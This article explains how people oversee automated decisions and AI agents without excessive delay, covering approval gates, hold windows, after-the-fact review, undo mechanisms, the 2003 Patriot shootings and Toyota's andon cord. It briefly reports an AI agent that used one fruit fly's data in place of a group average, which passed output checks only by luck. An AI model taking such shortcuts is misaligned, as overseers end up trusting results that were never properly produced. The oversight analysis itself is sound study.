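# Human oversight of automated decisions without procedural delay

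## What it means to oversee an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving people the job of watching what software decides or does, and the power to change it. The software might decide who qualifies for a public benefit, accept or refuse a loan, or pick a drone's route. It might also be an AI agent, a program that takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out, for example by editing files or spending money. Some of these systems use machine learning and others follow fixed rules written by a programmer, but either kind can be wrong about a particular case.

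Organisations usually automate decisions to make them faster, so much of the gain disappears if every decision waits for a person. But if no decision waits, the person overseeing them may learn of a mistake only after the decision has taken effect. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes both problems for AI agents: an agent loses much of its practical value if users have to review every action, and users with too little visibility or control have oversight in name only.

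### Monitoring and intervening

Most definitions of oversight share two core activities, monitoring and intervening. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

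*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition, developed from a 2025 seminar spanning computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

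The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd. Somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. The test of effectiveness excludes more, because a person at a screen who never prevents any harm fails it, however diligent they look. How much reduction is "sufficient" remains open, and probably has to, because the answer is different for a film recommendation and a cancer diagnosis.

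In this framework, monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. It can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it.

Intervention can mean many kinds of act. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. Passi and Singh, writing about agents, list pausing, redirecting, revising, rolling back and shutting down. Retraining only helps with future decisions, so for questions of timing it is more useful to define an intervention narrowly, as any act by which an overseer holds, changes, reverses or stops an automated decision.

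According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need not only a formal right to intervene but also the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and intervening must be feasible at that moment, given the effort, cost and delay involved. For example, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the right to override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

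### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a task layer, where the work is done, and an oversight layer, where it is supervised. Their example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, highlighting suspect regions and giving a probability. The task layer contains the tool, the clinicians who read the scans, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and any software that helps them. These are roles, so one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses the tool and overrides its mistakes works in both layers.

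The oversight layer usually contains further layers, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides individual outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in a patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight addresses patterns across many cases, as when a designer sees that the tool is drifting and retrains it or changes how staff work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

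Information has to move between these layers in both directions. A radiologist can correct one report but usually cannot repair the model, so a repeated error has to reach someone who can. Radiologists also need to hear from the people who review results in aggregate, because unfair treatment of one group of patients may become obvious only over a month of scans.

Delay comes mostly from the real-time layer. A monthly audit can run alongside the work without holding up anyone's scan, but requiring a person to check each report before it goes out delays every report. The real-time layer is also where a person can still prevent the harm from a particular decision, so the EDPS treats it as the most consequential stage of oversight.

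### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the process waits for their contribution and cannot produce a decision without it. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and may step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

On a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a computer at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these neighbouring levels. If the reviewer is at lunch, an approval gate (level 5) holds the action until they come back, while a hold window (level 6) lets it go ahead when the time runs out. The two designs differ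 in their default on silence, meaning what happens to a pending action if nobody responds. A hold window still delays every decision, but the delay has a limit that does not depend on how busy the reviewer is.

One system can combine these arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity in advance. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the car has a human in the loop without specifying which decision is meant.

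Baum and Laux argue that approving decisions does not make a person an overseer. In their view, an overseer stands outside the normal process, prepared and positioned to correct it, whereas an approver is a part the process needs to run. They worry about approvers who click yes every time without judging anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and holds that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

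The worry is sound, but it concerns how well the person does the job. A reviewer at an approval gate who reads a case and refuses it has changed the outcome, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. It is therefore simpler to define an overseer broadly, as anyone assigned to watch an automated process and able to change what it does. A reviewer is an overseer who checks individual decisions. Whether a reviewer's scrutiny declines over many similar requests, a problem known as approval fatigue, is then a question for evidence rather than definition.

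Other critics would drop the image of a loop altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to control engineering, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A system that decides on loans has no such return path. They object that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label which leaves out what the person can see, when they can act and whether acting makes any difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses train the model.

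The complaint is hard to answer where it concerns marketing. But one of the design questions Wilson and colleagues want people to ask is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or acts only when someone tells it to. The first arrangement is usually called having a human "on the loop" and the second having a human "in the loop", so their question keeps the distinction and drops only the metaphor.

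### Where the time goes

Delay from oversight has three sources. The case may wait for a reviewer who is busy with other cases or has gone home. The reviewer then needs time to read the case, form a judgement and act on it. Once the reviewer has answered, the interrupted work has to start again.

The time a check takes depends on what the reviewer is checking. Passi and Singh describe a team of five AI agents asked to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to follow their steps would have had to read 7,230 words. Checking only the answer is much quicker, but it can miss serious flaws in how the agents reached it. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. It used data from a single fly instead,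 and by luck its result fell within the permitted tolerance. A reviewer who checked only the output would have accepted the result, and the shortcut was found only by reviewing the steps.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain why waits for a human reviewer build up. They studied one operator supervising several unmanned aircraft. People solve complex problems one at a time, so if two aircraft need help at once, one waits while the operator helps the other. When they added waiting times to their model, the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle fell by up to 67%.

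Most of that fall came from another kind of wait, the time before the operator realised that an aircraft needed attention. Even in a highly automated design, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this wait reduced the predicted capacity by 36%. It is mainly a problem for the person on the loop, because a process that continues without waiting for approval may give no signal that it needs attention. When a process stops for approval, there is a request to notice, and the time until somebody notices it is part of the queue.

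The burden of restarting is the easiest to overlook, because it comes after the reviewer has finished. *Counting the Wait* (2026) treats a wait imposed by a computer system as a brief interruption, and cites decades of research in which interruptions slowed work and increased errors and workload. In one experiment it cites, adding half a second to each interaction with a data-analysis tool led people to explore less of the data and form fewer hypotheses, and their performance stayed lower after the delay was removed. *Souffleur* (2026) adds that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert. A common explanation is that people start to forget their goal while their attention is elsewhere, and that reminders in their surroundings help them recall it.

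AI agents cause the same problem. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Eleven reported switching to other work while the agent ran, and they lost the context they needed to resume the task. Ten said they often stayed to watch, which tended to feel like wasted time. The sample was small and came from a single technology company, and none of these studies measured how people restart work after a formal approval. The studies make it likely that a five-minute hold takes up more than five minutes of a worker's time, but they don't establish how much more it would take in a benefits office or a hospital.

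It is important to distinguish the sources of delay because they have different remedies. A clearer summary of the case shortens the check, while a second reviewer shortens only the queue. Neither does much to help someone who has lost track of the case.

### Missed interventions and needless interruptions

An overseer, or a rule for when to call one, can fail in two ways. A missed intervention is a harmful decision that took effect although an overseer could have changed it, whether the overseer approved it or never saw it. A needless interruption is a request for human attention to a sound decision.

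Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how ready they are to report an error when in doubt. A simple count of mistakes combines the two. A more suspicious reviewer with the same sensitivity will catch more wrong decisions but also challenge more sound ones. Only better sensitivity, which might come from better information or training, can reduce both kinds of error together. Similarly, lowering the threshold in software that flags cases for review catches more errors but also sends more sound decisions to a person.

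Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) considers trains that use AI to spot people on the track. If the system misses a person, someone may die. If it mistakes an object for a person, the train brakes unnecessarily and may only run late. Judged by these consequences alone, a designer should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the paper also notes that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging than misses to people's performance and their trust in the automation. Most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that compared easily recognised errors found that the two types had similar effects on trust, so the finding may not apply everywhere. It is still a reason to doubt that delay is the only harm needless interruptions cause.

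*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) concludes that designers of AI agents need explicit criteria for when to involve a person, because continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation and too little would let unsafe actions through. Setting these criteria requires some way to compare the harm done by errors, interruptions and delays.

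### An invented benefits office

In public benefits, both mistakes and delays hurt the claimant. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

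The office described here and all its figures are invented. Its system decides claims, and reviewers can check and correct its decisions. Software flags some decisions as doubtful, for instance when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income. Harms and costs share one arbitrary unit so that a wrong decision, a check and a day's wait can be compared.

| Feature of the invented office | Figure |
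|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 20 |
| Harm from a wrong decision | 500 |
| Cost of one check | 5 |
| Time for one check | 6 minutes |
| Cost to the claimant of holding a decision for a day | 10 |
| Share of the wrong decisions seen that a reviewer corrects | 80% |
| Decisions flagged per day | 65 |
| Wrong decisions among those flagged | 16 |

The reviewers are good but fallible: of every five wrong decisions they look at, they let one through on average.

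## Stepping in before, during or after the action

An approval gate holds an automated decision until a reviewer approves it. A hold window delays the decision for a fixed time, then lets it take effect unless someone has objected. After-the-fact review lets the decision take effect immediately, and a reviewer checks it afterwards. The choice determines who has to wait and what happens if the reviewer never responds.

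### How the three timings work

At an approval gate, the software prepares a decision and stops. In the benefits office, it might determine that a claimant qualifies for nothing, draft the letter and add the case to a reviewer's list. The reviewer reads the case and either releases the letter or changes the decision. Meanwhile the claimant waits, and so does any work that depends on the decision. An absent reviewer can hold up a sound decision indefinitely. A gate also fails when the reviewer approves without reading the case, because the claimant then waits without gaining any protection.

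With a hold window, the software announces what it is about to do, then does it after a set time unless a reviewer stops it. This limits the claimant's wait, but when nobody steps in, the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the case and found nothing wrong or was off sick. The window may also be too short for anyone to form a judgement. A longer window gives reviewers more time but delays every decision, including those they have already read, so it makes sense to let them release a case early.

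In after-the-fact review, the decision takes effect immediately and stands unless someone intervenes. A flag, a random sample or a complaint may later bring it to a reviewer, who can reverse it or repair the damage. Because unreviewed cases delay nothing, a backlog can grow unnoticed, and errors often become harder to repair with time. In *GoEX*, a design for running the actions of AI agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that when feedback arrives late, other work may already depend on the mistake.

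### What each timing costs in the benefits office

Suppose every decision in the invented office waits a day for approval. The 1,000 checks cost 5,000 units, and the delay does claimants another 10,000 units of harm. Reviewers correct 16 of the 20 wrong decisions, which prevents 8,000 units of harm. Without the delay, the checks would produce a net gain of 3,000 units, but the delay turns this into a net loss of 7,000, so the office would do better with no review.

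Now suppose the office holds only the 65 flagged decisions. They contain 16 of the 20 errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those, averting 6,400 units of harm. This keeps four-fifths of the benefit with about a fifteenth of the delay. A gate and a one-day hold window cause the same delay here if the reviewers finish all 65 cases within the day.

| Arrangement | Checking | Waiting | Total cost | Harm averted |
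|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on all 1,000 decisions | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Hold on the 65 flagged decisions | 325 | 650 | 975 | 6,400 |
| After-the-fact review of the same 65 | 325 | 0 | 325 | 6,400 × the share of harm that can be undone |

Reviewing the 65 afterwards avoids the 650 units of waiting but undoes only part of the harm. Holding them gives a net gain of 6,400 − 975 = 5,425. If a late correction can undo a share *r* of the harm, reviewing afterwards gives a net gain of 6,400*r* − 325, which is larger when *r* exceeds 5,750 ÷ 6,400, or about 90%.

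The same comparison works for any decision. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, *s* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *d* the cost of the delay. The cost of checking is the same either way, so it drops out. Holding the decision averts *psH* of expected harm and costs *d* in delay, while reviewing it afterwards averts only *psHr*. After-the-fact review is therefore better when

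*p* × *s* × *H* × (1 − *r*) < *d*

The left side is the expected harm that a reviewer could prevent by acting early but could not undo by acting late. If it is smaller than the harm from delay, the decision should go ahead and the check should follow. For a flagged case in the office, *psH* is about 98 units and a day's delay does 10 units of harm, so after-the-fact review is better only if less than about a tenth of the harm in *psH* is permanent. If a day's delay did 50 units of harm, as it might for a claimant with no money for food, after-the-fact review would be better even if half the harm in *psH* were permanent.

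This assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors before and after the action, which may not be true. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to judge the result of an agent's action than the proposed action, especially when the proposal is a piece of code. If late reviewers in the office caught 90% of errors instead of 80%, they would need to undo only about 80% of the harm to match the hold. But seeing the result does not always help. In the fruit-fly case that Passi and Singh describe, the result looked acceptable and the shortcut was visible only in the steps. If late reviewers caught only 70% of errors, after-the-fact review would do worse than the hold even if they could undo all the harm.

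The sum also treats everyone's losses as interchangeable. Of the 65 claimants who wait, 49 have sound decisions and lose a little each, while permanent harm falls heavily on a few. An office might reasonably accept more delay than the formula would justify to protect those few. It should also apply the condition separately to each kind of decision rather than to the average case, because an overpayment is usually easy to correct, but a claimant who loses their home after a wrongful refusal does not get it back when the arrears are paid.

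### Drafts, staging and undo

Designers can arrange the work so that a check causes less delay, or they can make more of the harm reversible.

Staged execution reduces the delay by separating the preparation of an action from the step that gives it effect. In an email draft, for example, the writing is finished, but a person can still change or delete it. *MMLA* (2026) proposes a design for AI systems that adapt through memory. The system makes its proposals in a sandbox, where they cannot affect anything outside, and a separately governed component decides whether to carry them out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes a similar pattern in which an agent does the work and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them. The review calls this post-execution review, but it is an approval gate placed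 late in the process.

A late gate lets the check overlap with time that would pass anyway. If the benefits office sends all its payments in one batch each evening, a reviewer who reads the flagged drafts during the day delays nobody. The office then spends 325 units on the checks and averts 6,400 units of harm, regardless of how much of that harm it could have undone later. Some email programs similarly hold each message for a few seconds before sending it, so their "undo send" button stops a message that hasn't left yet rather than recalling one that has.

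A true undo restores things after the action has taken effect. Patil and colleagues built a program, GoEx, that runs actions proposed by a language model and lets the user reverse them where possible. It might keep a local copy of an email before deleting it. Keeping a copy of every earlier state uses memory and computing power, so they suggest grouping actions between checkpoints and rolling back a whole group at a time. Where no undo exists, they use "damage confinement", limiting in advance what the agent can do, such as letting it read email but not send it.

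The best available repair is often a compensating action, such as a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action, if one is available, for each outside effect since then. A refund does not undo the harm the customer suffered while without the money, such as being unable to pay rent for a week.

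*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The paper also sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
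|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leaves an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
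| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Disclosure is the clearest case of an effect that no backup can reverse. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi point out that people who have read a message still know what it said, and they class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. Their stricter view is better when the harm comes from what readers learned, because deleting a message is enough only if nobody has read it or its content was harmless.

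Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A late reviewer therefore has to check both the decision and what has happened since.

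The same action can be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box was recovered in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a prototype agent that works alongside its user. To allow for this uncertainty, its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does, but the effect of clicking a button varies, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

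People may disagree about these labels because they depend on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools that agents can use. Sufi then rated 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with the draft on only 75, usually choosing a less reversible class for the others. An action can also do serious damage before anyone reverses it, so *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by both reversibility and impact.

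Undo is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, and the survey notes that the last of these is rarer still. Undo also does not always reduce approval requests by much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free agent runs under a policy that would have required 1,904 approvals. Saving a copy before eligible additions to files removed only one. They tested a narrow kind of undo, so broader kinds might remove more, but designers should measure the reduction before relying on it.

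### When nobody answers

Public authorities have long had to decide what an unanswered request means, a problem lawyers call administrative silence. *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* describes two legal fictions for it, one treating silence as a refusal and the other as consent. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, notes that most legal systems use both.

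When a service business applies for authorisation, the EU usually treats the authority's silence as consent. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, requires the authority to process an application within a reasonable period that it has fixed and published in advance. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority can extend it once, for a limited time, if the case is complex enough to justify this, and it must give its reasons before the original period ends. If it still does not respond, the applicant receives tacit authorisation under Article 13(4).

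The European Parliament and Council also required authorities to acknowledge each application as quickly as possible, stating the period for a decision, the available means of redress and, where applicable, that silence will count as consent. If documents are missing, the authority must tell the applicant and explain how this may affect the deadline. These rules cover applications to public authorities rather than automated decisions, but they work like a hold window, in which someone who wants to act waits a fixed time and may proceed if the reviewer does not respond.

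Article 13(4) allows different arrangements where overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justify them. This exception matters because tacit approval benefits the applicant, but a neighbour affected by it may have had no chance to object.

The main objection to tacit authorisation is that it approves files nobody has read. Belgium faced this objection over environmental permits before the Services Directive existed. According to the judgment published by BAILII, a legal database, the Flemish government replied that tacit authorisations were few and that its authorities, knowing the consequences of silence, examined every application thoroughly. That is plausible, since a deadline with consequences can make officials more attentive. But the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium in June 2001. EUWID's *ECJ rules against tacit grant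 of authorisations* (2001) reports that the court found both tacit approval and tacit refusal incompatible with the EU's Waste Framework Directive.

WaterWorld's *Commission warns Belgium, Sweden and Finland about non-compliance with environmental laws* explains that several EU directives allow certain activities only after an authorisation that takes environmental requirements into account. An authority that has not read the file cannot have taken those requirements into account, whether its silence counts as approval or refusal. The rule on silence only determines who bears the consequences when a file goes unread.

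Still, a process needs a default for when reviewers don't answer, and the benefits office example shows that the right default depends on the case. Suppose the reviewers are away for a day and nobody reads the 65 flagged cases. If unanswered cases go ahead and nothing can be repaired later, the office saves 325 units of checking but fails to avert 6,400 units of harm that the reviewers would have averted. If the cases wait instead, the extra day harms claimants by 650 units, so waiting is the better default for absences of up to nine days. The other 935 decisions should go ahead without an answer, because only four of them are wrong and a check averts less than 2 units of harm per decision on average, while a day's delay adds 10.

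### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In combat, a person may have only seconds or minutes to respond, and people can die whether the default is to fire or to hold fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, describes two of its modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Semi-automatic mode is therefore an approval gate, and automatic mode is a very short hold window.

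During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small error rate could produce a fatal mistake.

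The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot system classified it as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The aircraft's identification equipment probably had a fault and gave no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

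The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, so they approved the launch in a hurry rather than vetoing it too late. But they also had little basis for a veto. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command's investigation, reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

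Commanders then tried to give themselves more time. Hawley describes how they kept the Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, that order left nothing to stop them from firing. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

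Official accounts of the error differ. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Central Command's summary, in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, describes two batteries that mistook the jet for a missile within seconds of each other. In either case, the tactical director did not realise that the order was the final decision. An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because it was made with hindsight.

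A longer pause would probably have saved the Tornado, but against a real missile it could have led to the deaths of the Patriot crew or the troops they were protecting. When both the action and the delay can do irreversible harm, changing the timing only exchanges one risk for the other, while better information can reduce both. The British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying hostile missiles were far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the identification system, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control.

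An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended operating the Patriot manually instead of automatically. According to Hawley, the Air Force had already gone further after the second shooting by allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's effect in combat remained unknown.

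## Ways to intervene while the process keeps running

After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force guarded against another accident with a rule that made the system almost unusable. A shutdown is seldom the best response to one bad decision, because it also stops the sound ones. An overseer can often pause one step, change the decision in one case, or hold one type of case until someone has found the fault.

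Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as a user action that temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process. A system has "intervenability" if its controls and displays support the full range of such changes. Emergency shutdowns and permanent changes to the system do not count as interventions, and Herrmann treats them separately.

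### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann's taxonomy covers both machines under continuous control, such as cars and heating systems, and software that decides separate cases, such as orders for a warehouse.

| Level | What the overseer does | Example from real-time control | Example from case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, then lets it resume | Stops a self-parking car until a group of children has passed | Delays one order until a storm is over |
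| 2 | Takes over, or changes one case | Steers past a construction site | Changes the quantity in one order |
| 3 | Alters data, a threshold or a rule for now | Lowers the car's speed on a scenic road | Stops the system treating certain goods as a priority |
| 4 | Tries out a change and watches the result | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Has a route planner avoid one road to see whether deliveries speed up |
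| 5 | Sets a temporary rule for the future | Reduces garden watering for some days | Delays certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Acts on several linked processes | Delays several household machines until the sun is out | Holds an order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it |

Higher levels require more planning. To pause a parking car, the driver only has to decide when it should continue. To change a threshold, the overseer has to predict what the new value will do. At level 4, the overseer is unsure of that prediction and has to watch the result and adjust. At level 5 the result comes later, and at level 6 it may appear in a different process.

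One of Herrmann's examples covers several levels. Software in a factory warns that a pump is about to fail because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator can reject the warning and keep a spare pump ready (level 1). They can also raise the limit at which the software gives a warning (level 3), then check whether it would still have given earlier warnings that proved correct (level 4). This check is worthwhile because a limit that prevents false alarms may also prevent correct ones.

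Herrmann derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. An intervention's level is not always obvious. Putting an order on hold is level 1 if nothing depends on the order and level 6 if other deliveries do. An overseer who presses "pause" may not know which level applies unless the screen shows what is waiting for that order.

The best choice is usually the narrowest intervention that covers the problem. In the invented benefits office, suppose one employer's payroll records arrive with the wrong dates. The error affects 40 of the day's 1,000 claims and would add 20 wrong decisions, which would do 10,000 units of harm. Halting every decision for a day while someone repairs the records would prevent that harm, but the delay would also do 10,000 units of harm, so the office would gain nothing. A temporary rule that holds only the 40 affected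 claims would prevent the same wrong decisions, and the delay would do only 400 units of harm.

### Why interventions should expire

Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off near junctions. Herrmann notes that they sometimes forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of a crash. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on with a signal.

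Having a changed setting expire also protects other people who use the same system. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for making a stronger cup. If the setting doesn't expire after one cup, the next person gets stronger coffee than they expected. If a changed threshold for detecting benefit fraud stayed in force, a reviewer starting the evening shift could make serious mistakes by assuming that the usual value still applied.

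An emergency stop ends the process, and the restart procedure can be slow and expensive. People therefore tend to avoid using it and let a flawed process run, or they find an unofficial way around it. An emergency stop is still necessary when any further action could be dangerous. But if it is the only control, overseers will probably tolerate many smaller errors that they could otherwise have corrected.

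A fixed time limit suits a truck passing a junction, because the driver can predict how long that will take. It suits a claim with a missing document less well, since the time may run out before the document arrives. In Herrmann's taxonomy, a pause on a case decision can also end when new information becomes available. A benefits office could combine the two rules by ending the pause when the document arrives and alerting a reviewer if it hasn't come within a week.

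Returning to normal running can be dangerous if people misunderstand it. Herrmann therefore requires that before, during and after an intervention, the interface show which parts of the process the person controls and which the system controls. In the second Patriot shooting, the tactical director ended what was in effect a pause without realising that the system would then fire.

Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so there is little evidence on how well one would work. Laboratory tests are also difficult, because the problems that prompt people to intervene are rare and hard to reproduce. But car factories have used one simple form of intervention for decades.

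### Toyota's andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a conveyor carries cars past a row of workers, each of whom has a set time to do their part. The workers assemble the cars, but the conveyor moves automatically and will carry a badly fitted seat to the next station unless someone signals a problem by pulling a cord or pressing a button.

According to a 1992 Toyota booklet, the signal lights a numbered lamp on a large overhead board, the *andon*, and a supervisor rushes to that station to help. Meanwhile, the line keeps running to the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends, and stops there only if the problem remains. The management consultant Mark Graban quotes the booklet in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026).

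When a Toyota worker pulls the cord to report a problem, the team leader has about 5 to 30 seconds to solve it before the line stops (Liker and Meier, *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, cited in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, 2026). If the leader solves it in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps running. In an example from Spear (1999), a worker has 55 seconds to install the right front seat of a Camry, and a designated helper must respond at once and solve any problem within the same 55 seconds.

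The line normally keeps moving unless someone objects, but after the first pull it stops unless someone confirms that the problem is solved. If the team leader is away, the line stops, so the absence is harder to overlook than in an ordinary hold window. A benefits office that sends its letters each evening could copy Toyota's arrangement by letting any clerk mark a letter as doubtful. A marked letter would go out that evening only if a reviewer cleared it first.

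The andon lamp also shortens the time before anyone notices that something needs attention, a delay that Cummings and Mitchell found very harmful. Toyota's *Production System* explains that the lamp lights up when a machine stops, so nobody has to watch the machine.

*Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design* (Flinchbaugh, 1998), an MIT thesis, reports that only about one in six pulls of the andon cord at Toyota stops the line. The figure comes from a Harvard Business School case study, and former Toyota managers confirmed it. The thesis also estimates that about 550 cars pass a station before a problem there stops the line. Together these figures imply one pull per station for roughly every 92 cars, or nearly three pulls per car in a plant with 250 stations.

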